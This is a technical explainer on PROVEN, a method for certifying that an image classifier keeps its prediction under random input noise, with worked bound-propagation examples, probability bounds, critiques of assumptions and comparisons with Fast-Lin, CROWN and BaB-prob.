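# PROVEN: probabilistic robustness certificates for neural networks

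## The problem and the linear bounds PROVEN starts from

PROVEN calculates a lower bound on the probability that a neural network classifier keeps its prediction when random noise disturbs the input. Suppose a network classifies a photographed digit as a 7, and the camera's sensor shifts the brightness of each pixel by a small random amount. The shifts have a known maximum size, are independent across pixels, and are as likely to brighten a pixel by a given amount as to darken it by that amount. PROVEN then gives a minimum probability, such as 99.99%, that the network will still score "7" above a chosen alternative, such as "1". It calculates this probability from a formula, without running the network on thousands of noisy copies of the image.

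*PROVEN* first appeared as a December 2018 preprint by six authors from MIT, IBM Research and the Russian institute Skoltech (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The final version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019, added Akhilan Boopathy of MIT as a seventh author and changed "Certifying" to "Verifying" in the subtitle (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The method builds on Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert, three verification programs from 2018 that lead author Tsui-Wei Weng had helped to develop. Those programs check whether any noise pattern within a given size limit, however improbable, can change the prediction, which is a stricter test than PROVEN's. PROVEN takes most of its method from them and reuses their intermediate results.

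### Margin, perturbation ball and worst-case radius

A classifier gives every class a numerical score and predicts the class with the highest one. Take an image x0 that the network assigns to class c, and pick some other class t as the rival. The margin is the difference between the two scores:

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x)

The original class scores higher than that alternative class as long as g(x) is positive. A digit classifier has nine alternative classes for each image, so a full check repeats the calculation nine times.

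The perturbation ball of radius ε contains every input whose pixels each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. It is shaped like a cube, but mathematicians call it a ball because distance here means the largest change to any single pixel. Pixel values in the PROVEN experiments run from −0.5 to 0.5, so a radius of 0.02 lets each pixel change by up to 2% of the full range.

The ideal measure of robustness would be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Verification programs usually compute a lower bound on that size, called the worst-case radius. It is the largest ε for which the program proves that no input within distance ε of the original changes the prediction. If the proof fails at some larger ε, a harmful input may exist within that distance, or the proof technique may be too weak to show that none does.

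### Why verifiers settle for a lower bound

The lowest margin is hard to find because of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the standard nonlinear component of these networks. A ReLU outputs max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Once it is fixed which units are "on" and which are "off", the whole network is a linear function and the lowest margin is easy to find, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

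Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced *Reluplex*, an exact solver that skips many of these cases, and argued that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, into a question about a network. A single ReLU can represent one such condition, because 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of three 0-or-1 inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A fast general method for checking networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

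The original proof had gaps; for instance, it never showed that the harmful input could be written with a manageable number of digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof and strengthened the result by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied a different ball, which limits the total change summed over all pixels. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. A fast verifier can still do well on particular networks, and their program, Fast-Lin, came within a factor of two to three of the exact answer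 on networks small enough for Reluplex to solve.

### Bound propagation, step by step

Fast verifiers approximate each ReLU by enclosing it between two straight lines. This approximation, called a relaxation, makes the calculation tractable but the result looser. Bound propagation then carries the lines through the network to bound the margin.

The program first finds an interval for each hidden unit's input y, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. In the first layer, moving every pixel by up to ε changes y by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which gives a lowest value l and a highest value u. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on and its output is y. If u is zero or less, the unit is always off and its output is 0. Neither case needs relaxation. A unit with l < 0 < u is unstable, because some images in the ball turn it on and others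 turn it off.

For each unstable unit the program then draws two lines:

- upper line: u/(u − l) · (y − l)
- lower line: a · y, with a slope a between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's endpoints on the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope in the permitted range keeps it at or below the ReLU.

The last step works backwards from the output. The margin is a weighted sum of the final hidden layer's outputs, where each weight is the difference between the last-layer weights of classes c and t. To bound this sum from below, the program replaces each unstable unit with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is linear in the layer's inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The program substitutes those sums, applies the same sign rule, and continues until only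 the pixels remain. The margin then satisfies g(x) ≥ A·x + d throughout the ball, where A holds one coefficient per pixel and d is a constant. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives an upper bound of the same form.

Fast-Lin also computes the intervals needed for units in deeper layers. It works forward one layer at a time, applying the same backward substitution to each hidden unit as though it were the output.

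Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs and no constants. Writing h for the output of a ReLU with input y, the network computes

- y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂ in the first hidden layer,
- y₃ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and y₄ = 2h₁ + h₂ in the second,
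- g = −2h₃ + h₄ as the margin.

At x0 = (0, 1) the margin is 6. With ε = 2, the first-layer intervals are [−5, 7] and [−10, 18]. Marzari and colleagues use plain interval arithmetic for the second layer, which gives [−36, 28] and [0, 32]. Only y₄ is always on. Since h₃ has a negative weight, its upper line 0.4375·(y₃ + 36) takes its place:

g ≥ −0.875y₃ − 31.5 + y₄ = −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5

Now h₁ has a negative weight and takes its upper line, 0.583·(y₁ + 5). The weight on h₂ is positive, so it takes its lower line, and for simplicity the example sets that slope to 0:

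g ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.88

The lowest value of this expression in the ball is −42. The exact minimum of the margin is −33, and interval arithmetic alone gives a lower bound of −56, so the linear bounds are much tighter than the interval bound but still not exact.

### Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert

The three programs share this scheme and differ mainly in the lines they use and the networks they handle. Fast-Lin handles only ReLU networks and gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, a = u/(u − l), so the upper and lower bounds on the margin have the same coefficients A and differ only in d.

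*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lower slope separately for each unit. It sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On the larger ReLU networks in the paper, this raised the worst-case radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin.

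However, this choice is a rule of thumb, and the smallest area at one unit does not always give the best bound on the margin. In the small network above, with the intervals unchanged, a slope of 0 for h₂ gives a lower bound of −42 on the margin, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.64 gives about −56, and CROWN's slope of 1 gives −66.

CROWN also works with activation functions other than the ReLU, including tanh, sigmoid and arctan. These curves bend upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If the input interval is entirely positive, a tangent bounds the curve from above and the chord between the interval's endpoints bounds it from below. If the interval is entirely negative, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound. If the interval straddles zero, CROWN uses tangents that pass through the endpoints and finds the points of contact numerically.

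*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended the scheme to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Earlier programs had to rewrite each convolution as a very large fully connected layer. CNN-Cert saves time by keeping the bounds in convolutional form, and it adds rules for common components such as max-pooling, batch normalization and residual blocks. It produces the same certificate as CROWN when both use the same lines at every unit, so its advantages in that case are speed and support for more components. Later verifiers such as β-CROWN still build on linear bounds of this kind.

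### The worst-case test and the search over ε

Once the program has A and d, the worst case takes one line of algebra. Let μ_L = A·x0 + d be the value of the lower linear bound at the unperturbed input, and let δᵢ be the change to pixel i. Then

A·x + d = μ_L + Σ Aᵢδᵢ, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε.

The sum is lowest when each pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that hurts most, down where Aᵢ is positive and up where it is negative. Each pixel then subtracts ε|Aᵢ|. Writing ‖A‖₁ for the sum of the absolute coefficients (the 1-norm), the prediction is safe against the rival everywhere in the ball if

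μ_L − ε‖A‖₁ > 0.

In the example with ε = 2, μ_L is −36.75 and ‖A‖₁ is 2.625, so the left side is −42 and the test fails. This is the correct result, because the true margin is negative at some points in that ball.

To find the worst-case radius, the program picks a value of ε, runs the whole procedure and applies the test. It raises ε after a pass, lowers it after a failure, and stops when the gap between the passing and failing values is small enough. If there are several rival classes, the radius is the smallest of those found for each class.

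The inequality can't be solved directly for ε, because A and d also depend on ε. A larger ball widens the intervals, which makes more units unstable and changes the lines. On the same small network with ε = 0.1, no unit is unstable. The margin equals x₁ + 6x₂ everywhere in the ball, so A is (1, 6), d is 0, and the test gives 6 − 0.7 = 5.3, which passes. These coefficients are very different from the ones for ε = 2. The smallest harmful perturbation of this network, calculated by hand, is 14/41, or about 0.34 per input, so the search for ε has to end below that.

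The bounds are also valid only inside the ball used to compute them. At the input (2, 1.5), x₁ + 6x₂ equals 11, which suggests a safe input, but the network's actual margin there is −33. Covering larger noise requires recomputing the intervals, the lines, A and d for a larger ball, and the same is true for PROVEN.

### Beyond the worst-case radius

A single harmful input anywhere in the ball rules out a worst-case certificate for that radius, even if random noise would almost never produce that input. Marzari and colleagues make the same criticism of exact verifiers, which treat an isolated failure the same as a large unsafe region.

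Weng and colleagues wanted to go beyond worst-case methods because these give no information about how robust a prediction is past the certified radius. They saw this as a particular drawback where failures are rare or where something is known about the distribution of the noise, such as noise from rounding when a device digitizes data, from preprocessing inputs, or from the environment. Noise from these sources is not chosen to move every pixel in its least favourable direction at once, which is the case the term ε‖A‖₁ guards against. PROVEN therefore keeps the lower bound A·x + d but, instead of minimizing it over the ball, works out how often random noise leaves it positive.

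## How PROVEN turns linear bounds into a probability

*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) describes PROVEN as a two-step calculation that first finds a linear bound on the margin and then bounds a probability. The second step involves only a weighted sum of random pixel changes and no longer uses the network.

### Theorem 3.1

Let X be the noisy input, and suppose that it always stays inside the perturbation ball. Inside the ball, the margin lies between the two linear bounds, written here as g_L (the lower bound, A·x + d) and g_U (the upper bound):

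g_L(X) ≤ g(X) ≤ g_U(X)

Whenever g_L(X) is positive, g(X) must be positive too. The noise patterns that make g_L positive are therefore a subset of those that preserve the prediction, and a subset can't be more probable than the set that contains it. The same reasoning applies to g_U, so

P(g_L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(g_U(X) > 0).

The left-hand side is γ_L and the right-hand side is a matching upper bound, γ_U. Theorem 3.1 of PROVEN consists of these two bounds, stated for any threshold a instead of zero.

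The theorem allows the pixels to depend on one another and follow any distribution, provided that X never leaves the ball. The published proof starts with two functions, one of which is never greater than the other at any possible input, then applies the result to linear bounds that Zhang and colleagues established only inside the ball. This makes no difference for noise bounded within the ball, but it causes a problem for Gaussian noise, which can fall outside it.

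### Calculating γ_L

Write δᵢ for the random change to pixel i. The lower linear bound at the noisy input is then

g_L(X) = μ_L + Σ Aᵢδᵢ,

and γ_L is the probability that this sum is positive.

If the pixel changes are independent and their distributions are known, convolution gives γ_L exactly. Convolution combines the distributions of two independent quantities into the distribution of their sum. With uniform noise, each term Aᵢδᵢ is uniform between −ε|Aᵢ| and ε|Aᵢ|. The sum of two terms with ranges of different widths has a trapezoid-shaped distribution, and each further term makes it smoother. Weng and colleagues recommend convolution only when the number of inputs is not large, and they did not use it in their experiments.

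For images with bounded noise they use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the limits of the noise and not its exact distribution. If the changes are independent, have mean zero and stay between −ε and ε, their Corollary 3.2 gives

γ_L ≥ 1 − exp(−μ_L² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)) when μ_L ≥ 0.

Here ‖A‖₂ is the 2-norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. When μ_L is negative, the corollary gives only the trivial bound of 0.

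Let S = Σ Aᵢδᵢ, so that the linear bound fails to be positive when S ≤ −μ_L. For any positive number s, this is the same event as exp(−sS) ≥ exp(sμ_L). By Markov's inequality, its probability is at most the mean of exp(−sS) divided by exp(sμ_L). Because the pixels are independent, the mean is a product with one factor per pixel. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²ε²Aᵢ²/2), so the probability is at most exp(s²ε²‖A‖₂²/2 − sμ_L). This bound is smallest when s = μ_L/(ε²‖A‖₂²), which gives the exponential term in the corollary.

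Corollary 3.2 also contains a formula for γ_U, but with a threshold of zero it always gives 1, so it doesn't help determine whether the prediction stays the same. The formula gives a value below 1 only if the upper linear bound is negative at x0. That bound is at least as large as the margin, which is positive at x0 because the network predicts class c there.

Gaussian noise has a separate formula, Corollary 3.3, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. Let V be the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each pixel and how the pixels vary together. Then g_L(X) has mean μ_L and variance σ_L² = AVAᵀ, and

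γ_L ≈ ½ + ½ erf(μ_L / (σ_L√2)),

where erf is the error function, a standard integral of the bell curve. Reaching 99.99% requires μ_L to be at least 3.72 σ_L. Unlike Corollary 3.2, this formula allows for correlated pixels.

### The search for the PROVEN radius

Setting the exponential term in Hoeffding's bound to 0.0001 and solving for μ_L gives the test for a 99.99% certificate:

μ_L ≥ √(2 ln 10,000) · ε‖A‖₂ ≈ 4.29 ε‖A‖₂

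PROVEN then searches over ε as it would for the worst-case radius, but uses this test instead of the worst-case one. Weng and colleagues report that this takes very little extra computation, since PROVEN adds only a few more rounds of the search.

In this test, ε is both the radius of the ball and the limit on the noise. The paper instead describes its experiments as limiting the noise to the worst-case radius. Read literally, that would make the probabilistic certificate pointless, because the worst-case certificate already guarantees the prediction for all such noise. The reported radii make sense only if the noise limit grows with ε, as in Corollary 3.2.

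A certificate for one noise limit also covers any smaller limit. The linear bounds from the larger ball remain valid, and reducing ε in Hoeffding's formula can only raise the probability.

### Why the radius grows

The worst-case test requires μ_L to exceed ε‖A‖₁, while the 99.99% test requires it to exceed 4.29 ε‖A‖₂. Under independent noise, harmful and helpful changes largely cancel, so the typical size of their sum depends on the 2-norm of A instead of the 1-norm.

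If all n coefficients have the same absolute value α, then ‖A‖₁ is nα and ‖A‖₂ is √n·α. This is the most favourable case for PROVEN, since ‖A‖₁ is never more than √n times ‖A‖₂. If the linear bounds stay fixed as ε changes, the PROVEN radius is therefore at most √n/4.29 times the worst-case radius. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the limit is about 6.5 times.

With 18 inputs or fewer, √n is below 4.29, so the 99.99% test is always stricter than the worst-case test. Hoeffding's formula therefore gives no benefit at that level for the five-input networks of ACAS Xu, a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance. The 99.99% test can also be stricter for a large image if a few pixels dominate A. It is therefore sensible to run both tests and keep the larger radius.

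Higher probabilities cost surprisingly little. Going from 99.99% to 99.9999% raises the multiplier from 4.29 to 5.26, and accepting 99% lowers it to 3.03.

### A worked example

The following network is invented for illustration and does not come from the PROVEN papers. It has 784 inputs and a single ReLU:

- z = 1 + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x0ᵢ), with every |wᵢ| = 0.05
- g = ReLU(z) − 0.25

At x0, z is 1 and the margin is 0.75. The 1-norm of the weights is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, and the 2-norm is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4.

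In the worst case, noise of size ε lowers z by 39.2ε. The margin reaches zero when this equals 0.75, so the worst-case radius is 0.75/39.2 = 0.0191. The ReLU is always on in a ball of this size, so Fast-Lin and CROWN need no approximation and both find this radius exactly.

Above ε = 0.0255 the unit becomes unstable, and the choice of lower line starts to matter. CROWN uses a slope of 1, because the interval for z always extends further above zero than below it. Its lower bound on the margin is z − 0.25, with μ_L = 0.75 and ‖A‖₂ = 1.4. The 99.99% test gives a radius of 0.75/(4.29 × 1.4), or about 0.125. PROVEN gets the full gain of 6.5 here because the linear bound is the same for every ε.

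Fast-Lin uses the slope a = ½ + 1/(78.4ε), which falls as ε grows. This gives μ_L = a − 0.25 and ‖A‖₂ = 1.4a. At ε = 0.1, the slope is 0.628, μ_L is 0.378 and ε‖A‖₂ is 0.0879. The ratio of μ_L to ε‖A‖₂ is 4.30, just enough for the certificate, so the PROVEN radius is about 0.100.

The true 99.99% radius depends on the noise distribution. For coin-flip noise, which moves every pixel by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1.4ε. Treating the sum as normally distributed gives a radius of 0.75/(3.72 × 1.4), or about 0.144. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √3, which raises the radius to about 0.25.

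| Radius | Value of ε |
|---|---|
| Worst case, Fast-Lin or CROWN | 0.0191 |
| PROVEN at 99.99%, Fast-Lin lines | 0.100 |
| PROVEN at 99.99%, CROWN lines | 0.125 |
| True 99.99% radius, coin-flip noise | about 0.144 |
| True 99.99% radius, uniform noise | about 0.25 |

CROWN's linear bound turns negative at exactly the same value of z as the margin does, so the relaxation does not reduce the certified radius here. The gap between the certified radius and the true one comes entirely from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every zero-mean distribution within the limits. Using convolution with CROWN's line instead would recover the true radius for either kind of noise.

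### What "99.99% confidence" means

Weng and colleagues call γ_L a confidence level. It is a probability over the noise, so if the sensor adds fresh noise to the same image many times, the original class will outscore the rival in at least 99.99% of cases on average. With Hoeffding's formula, PROVEN draws no samples, so there is no sampling confidence to report. Anderson and Sojoudi's method does use samples, so it needs both a permitted probability of misclassification and a probability that the certificate itself is wrong. They set the latter to at most 0.001% in their experiments.

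The figure is also not the probability that the ball contains no harmful inputs. In the worked example, the ball of radius 0.125 certainly contains some, because the exact worst-case radius is 0.0191, and an attacker who can choose the noise could find them.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) classifies PROVEN as sound but incomplete. PROVEN's certificates are correct, but it may fail to certify a prediction that meets the required probability.

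Each certificate covers only one rival class, and a digit has nine rivals. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so nine certificates at 99.99% guarantee that the prediction stays the same with probability at least 99.91%. Multiplying the nine probabilities would not be justified, because the same noise affects every margin. To guarantee 99.99% overall, each rival's failure probability must be at most one ninth of 0.01%, which raises the multiplier from 4.29 to 4.78.

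### Independence, zero mean and clipped pixels

Hoeffding's formula can be badly wrong if the pixels change together. Suppose all the weights in the worked example are +0.05 and a change in exposure brightens or darkens the whole image by 0.125, with equal probability. Darkening lowers z by 4.9, so the prediction fails half the time, although CROWN's lines give a certificate of 99.99% for independent noise of this size.

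This example also contradicts a remark in the 2019 paper suggesting that the result extends to correlated noise if the weighted sum is symmetric. The sum here is symmetric, since it is +4.9 or −4.9 with equal probability. Weng and colleagues list tighter bounds for correlated bounded noise as future work.

Independent noise doesn't have to be symmetric either, as long as its mean is zero. Corollary 3.2 assumes that each pixel's noise is symmetric around zero, and the proof uses this to reverse the sign of the sum. That step is unnecessary because Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to unusually low sums. The published version also requires "sub-Gaussian" noise, meaning that large values are at least as rare as under some bell curve. The 2018 preprint omits this condition, which all bounded noise meets.

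The mean matters much more, and clipping can shift it. The background of a handwritten digit is mostly black, the lowest possible pixel value. If a device clips anything below that value, coin-flip noise changes a black pixel by either 0 or +ε, with a mean of ε/2.

If every pixel in the worked example is black and every weight is −0.05, clipped noise at ε = 0.125 lowers the mean of z from 1 to −1.45, with a standard deviation of only 0.09. The noise almost always changes the prediction, yet the uncorrected formula still gives a 99.99% probability that the prediction stays the same. The remedy is to calculate the linear bound at the mean of the noisy image instead of at x0, and then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the deviations from that mean.

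### Gaussian noise and the edge of the ball

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it can fall outside the ball in which the linear bounds hold. Weng and colleagues address this with the three-sigma rule, limiting each pixel's standard deviation to ε/3 so that 99.7% of its distribution lies within ε of the original value.

That percentage applies to one pixel, but the linear bounds are guaranteed only if every pixel stays within its limits. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability that independent Gaussian noise stays inside a box by multiplying the probabilities for the separate inputs. For 784 pixels with limits at three standard deviations, this gives 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%, so about 88% of noisy images have at least one pixel outside its limits. Corollary 3.3, which is stated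 with "≈", is therefore an approximation and not a guaranteed lower bound.

Subtracting the probability of leaving the ball restores the guarantee:

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(g_L(X) > 0) − P(X leaves the ball)

With the three-sigma rule, the guaranteed probability can't exceed 12%. Widening the ball to about 5.3 standard deviations reduces the amount subtracted to 0.01 percentage points, so a value of 99.99% from the Gaussian formula becomes a guarantee of 99.98%. This guarantee also holds for correlated pixels, because the probability that at least one pixel leaves the ball is never more than the sum of the pixels' separate probabilities of leaving. But the ball is almost 1.8 times as wide for the same noise, which usually loosens the linear bounds.

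Later papers choose the ball by its total probability. Li and colleagues start from a bounded region that holds more than 99.999% of the distribution. In their tests on small networks, Wang and Tsiotras truncate the Gaussian to a ball that holds 99.7% of it. The probability guaranteed for the full Gaussian could be up to 0.3 percentage points lower than for the truncated one, which is minor at the 95% threshold they generally use but too much for a 99.99% certificate.

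However, the subtraction is often far too pessimistic. The linear bounds can fail only if the input to some hidden unit leaves the interval computed for it, and a pixel can leave the ball without causing this. For a first-layer unit with weights w, the interval extends ε‖w‖₁ on either side of the unit's value at x0. Under the three-sigma rule, independent noise gives the unit's input a standard deviation of at most ε‖w‖₂/3. If the unit has 784 equal weights, the edge of the interval is 84 standard deviations away, and the noise will practically never reach it. If it depends on a single pixel, the edge is only three standard deviations away. The Gaussian formula may therefore be very accurate for networks whose units each combine many pixels, but a guarantee would require checking every unit, which Corollary 3.3 does not do.

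## How tight the certificates are

Weng and colleagues measured PROVEN's gain over worst-case verification by calculating both radii for the same test images. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and TinyImageNet (both small colour photographs). The networks ranged from two layers of 20 units to about 10,000 units in total. Each reported radius is an average over 10 images for fully connected networks and over 100 for convolutional networks (CNNs).

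### The 2019 results

In the table, 2×[1024] means two layers of 1,024 units each. The linear bounds come from CROWN for the fully connected networks and from CNN-Cert for the CNNs.

| Network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN radius at 99.99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024], ReLU | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 1.76 |
| MNIST 4×[1024], ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR 7×[1024], ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 1.11 |
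| MNIST 2-layer CNN, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 3.50 |
| TinyImageNet 7-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 1.02 |

The paper's abstract gives gains of 1.8× and 3.5×, which are the best results under bounded noise for a fully connected network and a CNN, respectively. Both come from two-layer MNIST networks. The abstract also mentions CIFAR, but no CIFAR network gained more than about 1.2×. The best improvement in the 2018 preprint by Weng and colleagues was about 75%, and the 3.5× figure came with the CNN experiments in the 2019 version.

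Ten images is a small sample, so the 2019 paper recomputes some of the averages with 100 random selections of images. For CIFAR 7×[1024], the 10-image average of the PROVEN radius had a standard deviation of about 10%. The gain over the worst-case radius varied less, averaging 10.7% with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points.

The CIFAR radii are very small. If a camera stores brightness in 256 levels, rounding to the nearest level changes a pixel by up to 0.00196 on the paper's scale. Rounding is one of the noise sources that motivated PROVEN, and the certificates for CIFAR 7×[1024] only cover noise of about that size.

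All these comparisons assume that the noise limit grows with ε, as in Corollary 3.2, although the paper's description of its experiments suggests otherwise. The paper also says that PROVEN searches for the ε that satisfies the corollary, which supports this assumption.

### Why deep networks gain so little

With fixed linear bounds, the PROVEN radius could be up to 6.5 times the worst-case radius for an MNIST image and almost 13 times for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 input values. The measured gains are far smaller, and the effect of lowering the required probability helps explain why.

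For a required probability γ, Hoeffding's formula gives the test μ_L ≥ k·ε‖A‖₂, with k = √(2 ln(1/(1 − γ))). Weng and colleagues calculated the radius for five values of γ:

| Required probability | k | CIFAR 7×[1024] | MNIST 2×[1024] | MNIST 2-layer arctan CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 4.29 | 0.00209 | 0.05560 | 0.13114 |
| 75% | 1.67 | 0.00210 | 0.05756 | 0.18872 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.00210 | 0.05779 | 0.20279 |
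| 25% | 0.76 | 0.00210 | 0.05798 | 0.21577 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.00210 | 0.05818 | 0.23028 |

On the CIFAR network, lowering the confidence from 99.99% to 5% increases the radius by half a percent, although it makes k about 13 times smaller. If A and μ_L stayed the same, the radius would grow about 13-fold.

μ_L falls to zero as ε grows because a larger ball widens the interval for each hidden unit, which raises the upper line of every unstable ReLU. Over an interval from −r to r, for example, the upper line is r/2 at zero, where the ReLU outputs 0. Each unstable unit with a negative weight therefore puts μ_L further below the true margin. Deeper layers start from intervals that are already too wide, so the errors build up. In the two-input network of the first section, raising ε from 0.1 to 2 lowered μ_L from 6 to −36.75, while the true margin at x0 stayed at 6.

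If the noise is symmetric, the lower linear bound is positive at most half the time once μ_L reaches zero, so even an exact probability calculation could not certify more than 50%. Based on the figures in the table, μ_L seems to reach zero at an ε of about 0.058 for MNIST 2×[1024]. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with exact convolution could therefore raise the 99.99% radius by only about 5%.

Weng and colleagues suggested that deep networks gain less because their linear bounds are looser and the variance is higher. The CIFAR figures suggest that the looser bounds are the main obstacle, because if variance were, a much smaller k would have raised the radius noticeably.

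Tighter linear bounds increase the certified radius far more than a lower required probability does. On MNIST 2×[1024], switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN raises the PROVEN radius by 56%, from 0.03572 to 0.05560. With Fast-Lin's bounds, even a required probability of 5% gives a radius of only 0.03814. The same switch to CROWN raises the worst-case radius by just 9%, from 0.02904 to 0.03158.

How CROWN chooses its lower lines probably explains much of this difference. In the first hidden layer, the unperturbed image puts each unit's input at the midpoint of its interval. CROWN's lower line touches the ReLU at that point, so it does not lower μ_L. Fast-Lin's lower line usually passes below the ReLU there. CROWN's steeper lines can also increase the coefficients in A, but this weakens PROVEN's certificates less than those of the worst-case test, because that test subtracts the full ε‖A‖₁.

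### Shallow tanh and arctan CNNs

By contrast, the radius for the two-layer arctan CNN grows by 76% between the 99.99% and 5% levels, so μ_L is still well above zero at the 99.99% radius and the probability bound matters too. The radius for the corresponding tanh network rises similarly, from 0.09987 to 0.15981.

The Gaussian results fit this explanation. With a standard deviation of at most ε/3, the Gaussian formula needs μ_L to be only about 1.24 ε‖A‖₂ for a 99.99% result. For the arctan CNN this raises the radius from 0.13114 to 0.20094, but for the TinyImageNet network it goes only from 0.07367 to 0.07368. (The Gaussian figures are only approximate.)

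Arctan units alone do not produce the large gain. A fully connected 2×[1024] arctan network has a PROVEN radius of 0.02796, only 33% above its worst-case radius, and lowering the required probability to 5% adds just 5%. Weng and colleagues do not explain why the shallow CNNs do so much better.

### What the random-noise attacks show

Weng and colleagues also tried to change predictions with random noise, using both uniform and coin-flip noise. For each network, they took 100 correctly classified test images, sampled up to 300,000 noise patterns and reported the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded. At ε = 0.25, uniform noise succeeded on 25% of images for a two-layer ReLU CNN trained on MNIST, and coin-flip noise on 72%. On a two-layer sigmoid CNN, coin-flip noise of the same size succeeded on every image.

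The paper concludes that random noise is a more serious threat than people had assumed. However, its success rates are not failure probabilities, because an attack succeeds if it finds a single harmful pattern, while a 99.99% certificate permits an average of 30 failures in 300,000 draws. The paper also does not make clear whether the limit of 300,000 applies to each image or to all 100 together.

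The attack noise was also usually far larger than the certified radius. The two-layer ReLU CNN has an average PROVEN radius of 0.064, but the attacks on it used noise between 0.20 and 0.30. On CIFAR, the attacks on a five-layer CNN used noise between 0.020 and 0.030, at least four times its PROVEN radius of 0.00465.

The exceptions are two tanh CNNs that Weng and colleagues trained on deliberately perturbed images to make them more robust. The two-layer network had an average PROVEN radius of 0.375, but coin-flip noise of size 0.20 succeeded on 26% of images, and noise of size 0.30 on 54%. The three-layer network had an average radius of 0.241, and coin-flip noise of size 0.20 succeeded on 15% of images. These results are consistent with the certificates, because some images have a radius well below the average and even a certified image can fail occasionally. But the experiment doesn't confirm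 the certificates, because it gives no failure rate for any individual image.

The attack results are also erratic. For the ordinary two-layer tanh CNN, coin-flip noise succeeded on 98% of images at ε = 0.20 and 99% at 0.25, but only 59% at 0.30. The paper does not explain this drop, so comparisons between noise levels are unreliable.

A more direct test of tightness would be to add noise at the certified radius and count how often the prediction changes. The 2019 paper does not report such a test. If the failure rate were far below 0.01%, the certified radius would be valid but smaller than necessary.

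### Splitting ReLUs with BaB-prob

Wang and Tsiotras better measure the cases PROVEN fails to certify. Their program, BaB-prob, starts with a PROVEN-type bound and refines it until it can determine whether the prediction holds with the required probability. "BaB" stands for "branch and bound", a general technique that divides a hard problem into easier cases and calculates bounds for each.

If the first bound leaves the question open, BaB-prob picks an unstable ReLU with input y and treats positive and negative values of y separately:

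P(g(X) > 0) = P(g(X) > 0 and y ≥ 0) + P(g(X) > 0 and y < 0)

Neither case needs a relaxation at this unit, so the program can recalculate the linear bounds and usually gets tighter ones.

The program then bounds each of the two probabilities. If the unit is in a deeper layer, y is a nonlinear function of the pixels, so the program uses linear bounds for y as well as for the margin. To get a lower bound on the first probability, it counts only the noise patterns that make the lower linear bound on g positive and the lower linear bound on y at least zero. For the second, it requires the upper linear bound on y to be negative instead. The sum of the two results is a new lower bound on the overall probability, and a similar calculation gives a new upper bound.

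BaB-prob returns "yes" once the lower bound reaches the required probability and "no" once the upper bound falls below it. Until then, it keeps splitting the case with the largest gap between its bounds. A case with no unstable units has no gap, so the process must end, although n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For the single-ReLU network in the previous section, one split removes the relaxation, even with Fast-Lin's lines.

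Wang and Tsiotras tested two ways of choosing which unit to split next. One works through the layers in order, so the linear bounds on y are exact whenever the program splits a unit. The other uses a score from worst-case verification, which estimates how much each split would improve the lower bound on the margin, and skips units whose own linear bounds are too uncertain. The first method did better on fully connected networks and the second on most CNNs.

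### How often PROVEN succeeds

The 2019 paper gives a GitHub address for PROVEN's code, but Wang and Tsiotras report that the code is not public. They wrote their own version for the comparison, so their results may differ from those of the original program.

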